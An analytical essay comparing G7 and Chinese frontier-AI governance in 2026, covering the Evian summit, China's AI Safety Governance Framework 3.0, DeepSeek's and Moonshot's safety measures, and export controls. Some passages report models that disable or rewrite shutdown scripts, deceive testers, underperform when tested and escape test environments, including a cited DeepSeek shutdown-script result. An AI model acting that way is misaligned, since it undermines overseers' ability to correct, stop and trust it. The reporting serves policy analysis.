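Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. Canada backed the idea. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international forum that would help set standards for testing models. He also said that AI safety should not be left to technology companies, according to Leicester and Chan in *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI*.

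Macron combined some of this into a plan for a platform on which "a number of democracies" would set common standards and share what they learn about cybersecurity. At the closing press conference, he said that the leaders had agreed on the plan and that ministers would finish the work in September (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*).

### Where the AI clauses are

Press accounts of the outcome contradict each other. Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* reported that the leaders did not agree on a joint declaration. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quoted a joint statement in which the leaders gave officials new tasks on frontier AI.

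At the Evian summit, the G7 leaders adopted nine statements, none of them about AI as such. *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance* (Kirton, 2026) lists their subjects, which range from Ebola to drug smuggling. The AI clauses that journalists and analysts quoted come from the statements on economic growth and children's safety online.

| Subject | Where it appears | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
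| Frontier AI and the economy | Growth statement | Finance ministers and central bank governors are to discuss risks and opportunities |
| Frontier AI and cybersecurity | Growth statement | The G7's cyber experts are to share more information and identify good practice |
| "Technology leakage" | Growth statement | Members will keep exchanging information on weak points in strategic sectors |
| Chatbots and children | Call on minors' safety | Providers should make protective settings the default |
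| Common standards for assessing AI models | Call on minors' safety | Support for research that measures effects on minors |
| Platform of democracies | Macron's press conference | Further work by ministers |
| "Trusted partners" | Diplomats' accounts to the press | An idea under discussion |

The G7 call on minors includes a clause on "common standards in assessments methodologies", whose stated purpose is "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety". Readers have often misunderstood this clause, which Bitter cites as a unanimous agreement on common standards for AI models, as if it covered the testing of frontier systems in general. The leaders did not agree at Évian on a common way to test whether a model can help build a weapon or escape human control.

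The G7's agreement on frontier models, set out in its *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), is mostly a request for more discussion. Kirton rated the summit's performance as strong overall, but the only technology achievement in the assessment is the protection of children. Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) judged that France had achieved as much as anyone could have expected, but that this fell well short of what the world needs.

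### What the leaders said about China

In the growth statement, the G7 leaders criticised "non-market policies" and excess industrial capacity, and told countries with large trade surpluses to rely more on domestic demand, but they did not name China. Bertuzzi, Liboreiro and Vakulina call the references to China unmissable in *Six takeaways from the G7 summit in Évian* (2026). "Technology leakage" is also easy to read as a reference to China, though the leaders did not specify whose leaks they were worried about.

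They were blunter in person. China came up several times at the lunch, according to one participant's notes, which POLITICO saw. Victor Riparbelli, who runs the British AI company Synthesia, said afterwards that the G7 and its allies had to win the AI race and keep "autocratic countries" from taking the lead. Macron told reporters that democracies had to regulate frontier models better to keep them out of the hands of authoritarian regimes and people who threatened democracies' security.

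On economic questions Macron was more conciliatory. He said China had to deal with its subsidies and overcapacity, but Europe had to invest more and the United States had to reduce its deficits. He said he did not reproach China for stockpiling critical minerals. He also pointed to the video conference of 11 June, at which the G7 had discussed economic imbalances with China, and promised China "a seat at the table" as that work continued. He made no such offer on AI. This is a little odd, because China is the second power in frontier AI, and France was willing to talk to it about an economic problem that France thought China had helped to cause.

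### Beijing's answer

China responded on the last day of the summit. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that Beijing was speeding up work on a global AI cooperation organisation and invited every country to join, according to The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026). Zhao Haibing, a vice chair of the National Development and Reform Commission, criticised "closed, exclusive and monopolistic approaches" to developing technology. He also promised to support the UN's leading role and to help developing countries.

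The Next Web takes the timing as deliberate and the words as aimed at Washington. The target is hard to doubt, but the timing is less certain. Wang and Zhao were speaking at the launch of a white paper on global governance, which officials would normally have prepared well before the order to Anthropic, and China had proposed the organisation almost a year earlier. The order did make Chinese diplomats' long-standing warnings against depending on American technology more persuasive, because Washington had cut off its closest allies without notice. Meanwhile, Chinese developers were offering open-weight models that users can download and keep.

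The offer and the order were not quite alternatives, because Wang was inviting governments to join an organisation that would not give them a model as capable as Mythos. Joining the Shanghai organisation would do little to help a European bank find the flaws in its own software before an attacker did.

### What became of the plans

Macron said on 17 June that he expected progress on access within weeks (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). A month later, Bitter still described the "trusted partner" programme as something that had been reported. There has been no public sign since then that the governments agreed on a list of partners, conditions for joining, or whether the partners would be countries or companies. The idea may have turned into private arrangements between Washington and individual allies, which would leave little trace.

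The platform of democracies has made a little progress. The G7 digital ministers met online on 20 October 2026 to discuss AI security and the protection of minors (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). France, as chair, then issued a statement on the security of frontier AI that listed a high-level group of specialists as one option for further work. Macron had promised more in June, when ministers were due to finalise the plan in September. China had also issued a chair's statement in Shanghai.

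The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027 and will then set the agenda for any platform. It also controls access to most of the models that the other members want.

### Is a club without China worth having?

The best argument for keeping the group small is that its members need to share sensitive information. If a model can find serious flaws in banking or hospital software, the people who defend those systems should hear about it before attackers do. Few governments would pass such a warning to a country whose hackers they suspect. The members also have similar legal systems and are home to most of the leading Western developers, so they could put a testing standard into practice quickly. After the lunch, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke of "shared security interests and a common responsibility to lead".

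Bitter objects that the G7 has made itself the main place where rich governments and leading AI companies coordinate, in a framework that "excludes China altogether" and so can hardly claim to be legitimate for everyone. Leaving China out also creates a practical problem, because a standard for testing whether models can help with biological weapons protects people only as far as developers follow it. If American companies hold back a dangerous capability and a Chinese company releases it in an open-weight model, a would-be attacker can use the Chinese one.

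Some doubts come from within the G7. Mensch warned in the POLITICO interview that owning and enforcing standards is a good way for American companies to become "unassailable" abroad. After the order to Anthropic, a European government might reasonably worry more about this than about China's absence.

China's absence matters more for some tasks than for others. For warnings about software flaws, the group is meant to keep rivals out. For safety tests, China's absence is a weakness. The leaders made it worse by presenting common standards as a way to keep AI from authoritarian regimes, which gives Beijing a reason to reject the standards whatever their technical merit. The reporting scheme would be the easiest place to start including China. Companies' answers are public and the OECD gives them no confidential information in return, so the G7 would lose no secrets by accepting a report from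 a Chinese developer.

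## Do China's safety rules ask for the same things as the G7 code?

China's main technical text on AI safety covers almost every risk in the G7 code and describes some in more detail. Both texts are voluntary. China also has binding rules for AI services, but these deal mostly with content and much less with weapons, hacking or loss of control. Some G7 members also have their own laws, such as the EU's AI Act.

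### Three versions in three years

The Chinese text is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a standards committee, develops it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration and has published a new version every September since 2024. TC260 presented the *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) as a way to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative.

The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework concentrated on risks inherent in the technology and risks from its use. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025) describes that version as closer to a "declaration" of goals. The first version already mentioned, as an extreme case, AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* credits the committee with substantial coverage of frontier risks.

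The second version, in September 2025, kept the same structure. The main changes were finer risk categories and a set of principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025). Sheehan and Singer explain that the committee was responding to the past year's worldwide spread of open-weight models and the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the new version a "major leap" because its core aim was now to keep the technology under human control, China Daily reported. This slightly overstates the change, since China had already asked for human control in the 2023 Initiative.

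TC260 released the third version on 14 September 2026. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV's *News 1+1* (2026) that the biggest change was the attention to AI agents. Wen said that models had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks since late 2025, and that what an agent does online can now affect the physical world.

The committee therefore gave agents and robots their own categories. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a Korean commentary, compares the appendix on agents to a personnel system. An organisation should give each agent an identity and no more access than its task needs, and a person should approve any high-risk action. When it retires an agent, the organisation should cancel the agent's credentials and shut down whatever is still running. The third version also has five risk levels and conditions for regulatory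 sandboxes, supervised trials where a company can make mistakes without the usual liability.

### Loss of control, weapons, hacking and open weights

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists loss of control under two headings. The first is "inherent" risk, which covers flaws in models, algorithms, data and hardware. The committee warns that a model may break rules to finish a task, take system privileges or outside resources without permission, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. It cites industry reports of models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores.

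The second heading is "secondary" risk, meaning the effects of AI on society, the environment and ethics. Under this heading, the committee includes the possibility that AI escapes human control altogether. The "inherent and secondary risks" in Xi's July speech therefore probably cover loss of control under both headings.

The framework is also relevant to Rebecca Arcesati's doubt about whether Chinese officials mean AI systems with aims of their own. The regulator's technical advisers clearly know about models that deceive and resist shutdown. But they describe models doing this in pursuit of a task or goal, and do not say whether a model could have a goal that nobody gave it. They go further in the preface, writing that AI has begun to improve itself and that whether its speed and direction will outrun human control deserves "attention and vigilance".

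The second version had already covered weapons. According to OhmyNews, the third includes all the catastrophic risks in the American debate, along with many that the American documents leave out, such as threats to state ideology and damage to cultural diversity. In the chapter that covers models lying to their testers, TC260 also lists other countries' export controls as an inherent safety risk, because they can cut off chips and software.

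TC260's material on hacking is more specific than anything in the G7 code. TC260 says that a novice can now direct a complex attack in ordinary language, and that defences that rely on fixed rules may fail against software that adapts. It also warns that agents may start an attack on their own while pursuing a legitimate task.

The committee is more even-handed about open-weight models. Users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy. But a closed model's safeguards are opaque and hard for outsiders to audit. The committee does not say which problem is worse. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not yet decided how to balance them.

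### Which Chinese requirements are law?

The framework is not legally binding, but Wen called it a yardstick for regulators to judge companies by, which gives companies a reason to follow it. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst interviewed in The Indian Express's *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, notes that the third version calls for developers to check safety during training. It gives outside evaluators no enforceable right to observe those checks.

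China's main binding rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, issued in 2023. They apply to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China. A service may need registration and a security assessment before launch, and the company has duties on content and user protection afterwards. Regulators can also inspect the service's training data and algorithms.

Labelling is also compulsory. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration issued rules that require two kinds of label on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, one that users can see and one hidden in the file's metadata (Singh, 2025, *China moves to boost AI oversight with focus on safety, data protection*).

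Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that these rules led some companies to hold back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators worked out the first approvals. Approval has since become more like registration, but companies still have to run a battery of tests and submit the results. Sheehan said the overwhelming majority of that work concerns political and social content. A company could pass without anyone testing whether its model can write malware.

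Several other texts sound more binding than they are. In May 2026 three agencies issued a policy on AI agents that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* describes its contents as rules under which developers must be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say. But Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）* (2026), a legal commentary, classes it as a policy document. A 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentioned AI but created no new binding duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. TC260's September 2025 guide to AI emergencies is a practice guideline and does not explicitly address frontier risks.

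This may change soon. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) reported that agent safety was among TC260's priorities for 2026. Chinese officials have begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Outlook India that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

### What Chinese companies have promised

The best-known joint pledge is the one that 17 companies signed in December 2024. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the industry ministry's research body, has a central role in such commitments and in safety evaluations, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. But signing a joint pledge is easier than writing a detailed policy, and for some time Chinese developers were missing from the lists of companies that had written one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*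 counted twelve developers with published policies on catastrophic risk, including companies from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates but none from China.

DeepSeek published such a policy on 3 December 2026. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes it as the first Chinese frontier policy written specifically for open-weight release. A model cleared for DeepSeek's own website now needs separate approval before the company publishes the weights. DeepSeek assesses four dangers: cyberattack, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each, it compares the new model with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones.

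- At level 1, the model is weaker than the best open model, and DeepSeek can release it under standard procedures.
- At level 2, it matches or beats the best open model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must reduce the risks, test the model without its guardrails, consider a phased release and get approval from its ethics committee.
- At level 3, it reaches the level of the leading closed models. DeepSeek may publish the weights only if its analysis documents a safety margin below critical thresholds, and the ethics committee must approve here too.

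Testing without guardrails is the most useful part because the filters on DeepSeek's website do not come with the downloaded weights. Testers can learn little from the website about what a downloader could do.

The weak point is that the standard for level 1 depends on comparison with other models, so it loosens each time a rival publishes a more dangerous open model. The comparison has some logic, because a model adds little danger if attackers can already download a better one. But a series of releases that each add little danger could still add up to a serious one. DeepSeek also relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and does not commit to publishing its full analysis for level 3.

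### The safeguards side by side

| Safeguard | G7 code | Chinese law | Chinese guidance and company policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk list | Weapons, hacking, damage to infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train others | Mainly unlawful or politically unwelcome content | Weapons, hacking and loss of control, plus content, social effects and supply chains |
| Testing before release | Developers should test at several stages | Security assessment for public services | Safety checks from training onwards; DeepSeek tests open weights without guardrails |
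| Outside evaluation | Independent tests should supplement the developer's own | Regulators can inspect training data and algorithms | Third-party checks and spot checks by regulators |
| Incident reporting | Developers should share information with governments, researchers and one another | General duties on cyber incidents and data leaks | A guide to grading and handling AI incidents |
| Public reporting | Developers should publish abilities, limits and risk policies; the OECD posts company reports | Companies submit test results to the regulator | DeepSeek promises a risk statement with each new model |
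| Content marking | Developers should help users recognise AI content | Visible and hidden labels | Better tools for identifying and tracing content |
| Security of model weights | Protection from hackers, thieves and disloyal staff | None specific to AI in force; draft export licences for the largest models | Theft and tampering are on the list of risks |
| Penalties | None | Administrative penalties; a service that fails its assessment cannot launch | None |

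China's safety rules and the G7 code overlap most in the risks they name and in asking developers to test models throughout their life. They also ask for much the same thing on labelling, but China has gone further by making it compulsory. A company with a good safety team could use one set of tests for weapons and hacking risks to satisfy both.

Similar words can also cover different duties. The outside evaluation that G7 leaders ask for means tests by independent experts, while in China the outsider with legal powers is the regulator. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an official at a Chinese government research institute said that under the framework's third version, companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. A regulator can demand documents that an independent expert cannot, but is less likely to publish them or to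 criticise the government's own priorities.

Transparency differs in a similar way. Companies disclose information to the public under the G7 code, but to a government office under the Interim Measures. A Chinese company may therefore have told the government a great deal about its model even though a foreign researcher can find almost nothing.

Rules on the security of model weights are even harder to compare. With the sixth action in the code, the G7 leaders wanted developers to protect their weights from theft. That action hardly applies to a company once it has published its weights, and none of the eleven actions deals separately with open-weight models. This gap is partly due to the code's age, since the G7 adopted it in 2023, before the best Chinese open models existed.

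### A developer with a model that can hack

Suppose a developer has trained an open-weight model that is very good at breaking into computers, and wants to publish it.

Under the G7 code, a developer should have its own staff and independent experts test the model's offensive hacking ability in a secure environment. It should reduce the risks it finds and publish what the model can do. It should also look for misuse after release, which is difficult when users run the model on their own machines. If it follows these steps, it can release the model however well it hacks. The code is voluntary, so a developer that skips them all breaks no rule.

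In China, the Interim Measures cover services to the public, so the developer may fall outside them if it only uploads weights. If it also runs a chatbot, it will need an assessment, but mostly of the chatbot's content. The framework directly addresses both hacking and the removal of safeguards, but it is only advice.

Export law may soon matter more than either China's safety rules or the G7 code. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would ban the export of AI that is highly successful at producing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping sandboxes or copying itself. Exporters would need a licence for a second group of technologies, including tools that find and exploit software flaws, and for the weights of the most advanced models. One threshold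 is two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) gives Moonshot's Kimi K3 as an example of a model that size.

The commerce ministry also promised automatic licences for open-source releases and said the controls would not cover technology that is already public, according to etnet's *中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術* (2026). So the developer could expect a quick licence if officials treated its model as a large model or a tool for finding flaws, but it could not export the model at all if they treated it as a generator of malicious code. A general-purpose model with strong hacking skills could plausibly fall into either category.

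ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that the exemption for public technology gives companies a reason to rush releases before the rules take effect. The ministries have already introduced temporary registration for exports of the listed technologies. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may mean open-source releases.

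If the ban takes effect, a Chinese official could stop the release because of the model's hacking ability. The United States used a comparable power in June, when the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's models. In both countries, the power to stop a dangerous model comes from outside the safety texts.

### What Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro

About a week after the draft, Moonshot, a Beijing company, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the three-trillion-parameter class. The company had removed material on cyberattacks to make the model worse at hacking, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* in The Indian Express.

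Moonshot found that hacking content and exercises in finding software flaws had entered the model's training unintentionally, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Some of this material was in the text the model learned from, and the rest was in its reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The company removed the material from both and kept the general coding exercises.

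It then compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without these precautions, testing how well each could find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% and the unrestricted version scored 90.5%, so the precautions doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%.

That is a real reduction, and a user cannot undo it by switching off a filter, because Moonshot made it in training. But the model can still do most of what the unrestricted version can. The Next Web put the previous model's score at 33%, so even with the cuts, the public got a far better hacking tool than before. A user with enough computing power could also try to train the missing skills back in.

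Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Like DeepSeek's levels, this standard compares a model with others, including closed ones that most attackers cannot download. Under DeepSeek's later policy, a model like Moonshot's would be at level 2 if it was better at hacking than every other open model but worse than the best closed ones. Moonshot's training changes would count as reducing the risk. DeepSeek's staff would also have to test the model without guardrails and send the case to the ethics committee.

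Moonshot did much of what a developer should do under the G7 code. It identified a listed risk, measured it, reduced it and published the result. No Chinese law in force required it to remove the material. The draft ban may have encouraged the company, but training a model of this size takes months, so Moonshot almost certainly decided to filter the data before the 16 October announcement.

### How well do developers comply?

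The evidence is thin on both sides. For the G7 code, it consists mainly of the companies' own reports, which the OECD does not check for accuracy. Outsiders can learn more from the companies' separate safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored leading developers' policies on four aspects of risk management, and the median scores ranged from 16% to 21%. It also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation. The scores rate the written policies, so they are weak evidence of how carefully staff follow them.

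Companies can also rewrite a voluntary policy when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic replaced a policy that tied each capability level to required safeguards and included a commitment to pause development. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the replacement the most significant update so far. DeepSeek is equally free to revise its three levels.

Compliance with China's content rules is fairly easy to see, because companies spend many hours on the tests and have delayed launches to pass them. The government admits to gaps on frontier risks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre under the Cyberspace Administration, told CCTV News that China still lacks regular professional tests for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components, and weak guardrails. Without routine tests, companies can't show that they meet standards in these areas.

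Concordia AI tests frontier models itself and has published some of the best independent evidence. Its *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. According to ChinaTechNews, Concordia found in November that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's filters on, and in 40% with them off, as they would be in a downloaded copy.

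## Where do the two sides disagree on principle?

China and the G7 name many of the same risks, but they disagree about whose values AI should respect, who should write the rules, who may use the best technology and whether developers should publish their models. On all four questions, governments on both sides have acted in ways that are hard to reconcile with their own texts.

### Sovereignty and human rights

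China restated its view of sovereignty in a paper it took to a UN meeting on cybersecurity in July 2026. *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) says that all countries have the right to "independently choose their paths" in developing AI, and that none should have to take sides. The Cyberspace Administration's initiative on AI agents, from the same month, has a section on "respecting diverse governance models" (DigiChina's translation).

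The G7 leaders wanted common standards. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* asks developers to respect "the rule of law, human rights, due process" and democracy. It adds that states "must abide by their obligations under international human rights law".

Beijing can fairly point out that most countries had no part in writing the G7's principles. A standard that comes with a political test may also exclude governments whose cooperation is important for safety, particularly China's. Sam Daws of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative made a more practical case for respecting local cultures, telling Global Times that AI has to be useful in places as different as Albania and Zimbabwe.

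The G7 would answer that sovereignty protects governments, which can themselves misuse AI, for instance to track their critics. A country's freedom to choose its own path does not help citizens who had no say in the choice. Human rights law gives them something to appeal to, and it is not exclusive to the G7. China signed the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1998, though it has not ratified it.

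In writing, both sides leave room for compromise. The G7 leaders accept that jurisdictions may take "their own unique approaches" to implementing the principles. On the Chinese side, *China's vision for global AI governance*, from the Beijing security research centre Tsinghua CISS, calls differences between national rules understandable but warns that global governance will fail if every country writes entirely separate rules.

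The G7 also says less about its values than it once did. In 2023 its digital ministers wanted AI to develop "in furtherance of democracy, human rights, the rule of law", according to the text on the G7 Research Group's website. The G7's *Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (2026) does not mention democratic values, and it mentions human rights only in connection with protecting minors online. The Hiroshima principles still stand, but G7 members will find it harder to press others to accept language that they no longer use.

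AI exports create a difficulty for China's sovereignty principle. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) describes how political requirements are increasingly part of the design and operation of Chinese AI systems. The principle protects such choices within China, but a foreign government that adopts a model that has learned to avoid certain subjects may unintentionally import some of Beijing's choices.

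Taiwan's language model is an attempt to avoid that. It draws on Taiwanese government data, the languages of the island's ethnic minorities and traditional Chinese characters, which mainland China has replaced with simplified ones. Johanna Costigan doubted in the DigiChina forum that Beijing would support the project, but her prediction is not evidence that Beijing has obstructed it. The Chinese texts promise respect to countries, and Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so refusing support would not contradict them. The principle therefore protects a community's choices only if Beijing recognises its government.

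### Governments or a wider circle

China's position paper says, "State governance should not be replaced by private sector governance". Beijing also objects to "small-circle governance", which in practice means groups like the G7. It wants "participation of all stakeholders", but with governments leading and international rules made through the UN.

The G7 leaders promised to keep the Hiroshima texts up to date through "inclusive multistakeholder consultations". In their *Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023), they told ministers to consult academics, civil society and companies, including those in developing countries.

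A good democratic argument supports the Chinese position. Nobody elects the head of an AI company, and the most influential companies are in very few places. Wang and Jiang, researchers at a Fudan University centre, point out that a few countries and leading companies hold the advantages in computing power, data, models and standard-setting. A small country without an AI industry at least has a vote at the UN.

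The counterargument is that governments know too little about frontier models to govern them alone. Most of the engineers who build and test the models work for companies, and independent researchers and campaigners can raise dangers that a government would rather ignore. Also, only governments vote at the UN, including those that do not let their citizens choose them.

Neither side keeps strictly to its own model. China's agents initiative invites companies and research institutions to help develop the proposed standards, as CADE notes, and it calls for more involvement by small companies and open-source communities. China therefore includes a fairly wide range of participants, but it leaves little room for groups that campaign against the government.

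The G7 has been turning more towards business. At Évian, chief executives had lunch with the leaders. When the digital ministers thanked outside groups in May, they named those for business, technology, youth, labour and think tanks, but covered any others, including the civil society group, with "among others". That may just be careless drafting. But *The AI Governance Void* (2026), by the digital rights group Global Partners Digital, raises a similar concern about the New Delhi summit that February, complaining of the host's "visible cosiness" with technology companies. India is not in the G7, but its summit was the sort of broad gathering that G7 members favour.

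The United States has also shown that it will overrule a company when it thinks the stakes are high enough. In June, the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off foreign users. This put the state above the private sector, as China recommends, although China would not recommend acting without the UN. The department also acted without the consultation that the G7 had promised.

### National security and access

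In the position paper, China asks countries to refrain from "over-securitization, seeking technological monopoly or exclusionary arrangements". The closest G7 phrase is "the risk of technology leakage", in the leaders' growth statement from Évian. In that statement, the leaders also ask all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions", but that sentence is about energy and other commodities, not chips or AI models.

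China and many poorer countries object to depending on others for AI. A country that cannot buy advanced chips will struggle to train its own models, and if it rents American models, the US government can switch them off, as its order to Anthropic in June showed. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese industry analyst, argued in Global Times that no small group of powerful states or interests should be able to use AI to dominate everyone else.

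Supporters of controls reply that some AI is too dangerous to sell to everyone. A model that helps a bank find security flaws in its software can also help a thief find them, and chips that train a medical model can also train a military one. Trusted access is meant to address this by limiting the use of a model to banks and governments that can protect it. Its weakness is that whoever controls the model also decides who counts as trusted.

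The European members of the G7 partly agree with China about this. At Évian, Ursula von der Leyen argued that letting European citizens and companies use the best models was in the "mutual interest" of both sides, according to The National. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz went further and said that the potential of the new technologies should be "available for all countries". Neither was asking the United States to drop its controls on China. The diplomats behind the "trusted partners" idea presented it partly as a way to stop China from catching up, so the allies were objecting more to their own exclusion than to the principle of excluding countries.

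China then weakened its own argument with its draft export controls of October 2026, which cover much more than the hacking tools and large models described earlier. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the technologies that would need a licence include certain designs for AI and memory chips, methods for connecting more than 10,000 AI processors, and high-performing translation technology for Chinese and for ethnic minority languages. Restricting translation technology seems at odds with Xi's call for AI that increases understanding between civilisations.

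The commerce ministry defended the draft export controls on safety grounds. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes a spokesperson who warned that criminals or other non-state groups could use AI-written malicious code against critical systems. That argument is convincing for hacking tools, but much less so for chip designs. Analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) spoke of national security and of preventing the outflow of core technologies, which is close to what the G7 calls leakage. ChinaTalk cites a 2020 speech in which Xi said that protecting intellectual property was itself a matter of national security, a definition that could cover almost any valuable technology.

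Beijing had used such powers before the draft. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that had moved to Singapore, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal. According to ChinaTalk, similar deals would in future need an export licence even if the company had moved abroad. On 21 October, five days after publishing the draft, the commerce ministry again objected to American restrictions, as Xinhua reported in *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

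China has some defence against the charge of hypocrisy. The ministry said the controls were not aimed at any country, according to The Straits Times, whereas American chip controls single out China. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through apps and websites. And the new controls are not yet law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described them as a proposal on 3 December, more than two weeks after the consultation closed.

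One threshold in the Chinese draft comes from US policy. The draft would cover models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, a figure that appeared in a 2023 order by President Joe Biden and later in a US export rule. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025, and thirteen months later it cut off Anthropic's foreign users. The administration is reluctant to regulate AI in general but willing to restrict it in a particular case. China's approach is easier to predict, though according to ChinaTalk, no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the threshold. The largest had used about a fifth as much computing.

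### Publishing models that nobody can recall

China's 2025 action plan calls AI "an international public good" (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs translation), and in July 2026 Xi asked countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". The G7 digital ministers were warier of openness, and their *Vision on AI Openness Opportunities and Shared Language* (2026) says that governments should weigh it against "dual-use concerns, security vulnerabilities and supply-chain risks".

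The G7 ministers do, however, credit open models with lower costs, more innovation and greater independence for the countries that use them. Much of their text is about labels, because companies often call a model "open source" when they have published only part of it. The ministers distinguish four degrees of openness, from models released with all their training data to models whose weights come with limits on use. Most leading Chinese developers publish the weights but withhold the training data and code, so their models are open-weight, not open-source, by the G7's definitions.

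The case for publishing weights is strongest outside the rich countries. A university in Nairobi can download a model, adapt it to Swahili and keep it, whatever the American or Chinese government later decides. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, expected the American order to push more users towards such models, including Chinese ones. Some American companies also say they want these models to stay available. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reported on an open letter supporting open source from Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and others, but also asked whether they meant it.

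No one can withdraw a downloaded model. That makes it dependable, but it also means the model stays available even if researchers later find that it can help to make a weapon. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that hackers like open-weight models because they can run them on their own machines and change the settings. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. The case is worrying, but it doesn't prove that open weights were to blame, since the hackers might have managed with a closed model.

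Chinese officials seem to have taken the worry seriously for some time. In early July 2026, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had been meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies to discuss limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Nusca noted in *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (2026) that the talks covered both open and closed models, including some not yet public. Trivium China inferred in *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) that Beijing wanted the kind of control over releases that Washington was acquiring. Semafor pointed out in *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* that limits could undermine China's pitch to lower-income countries. Ten days after the Reuters report, Xi was in Shanghai encouraging open source.

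The October draft was milder than those reports suggested, since it exempted technology that is already public and granted automatic licences for open-source releases. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). As Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Beijing is keeping the models available while making clear that it can cut them off. That is enough to worry foreign users, and Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, expects uncertainty for Indian businesses that build on DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models.

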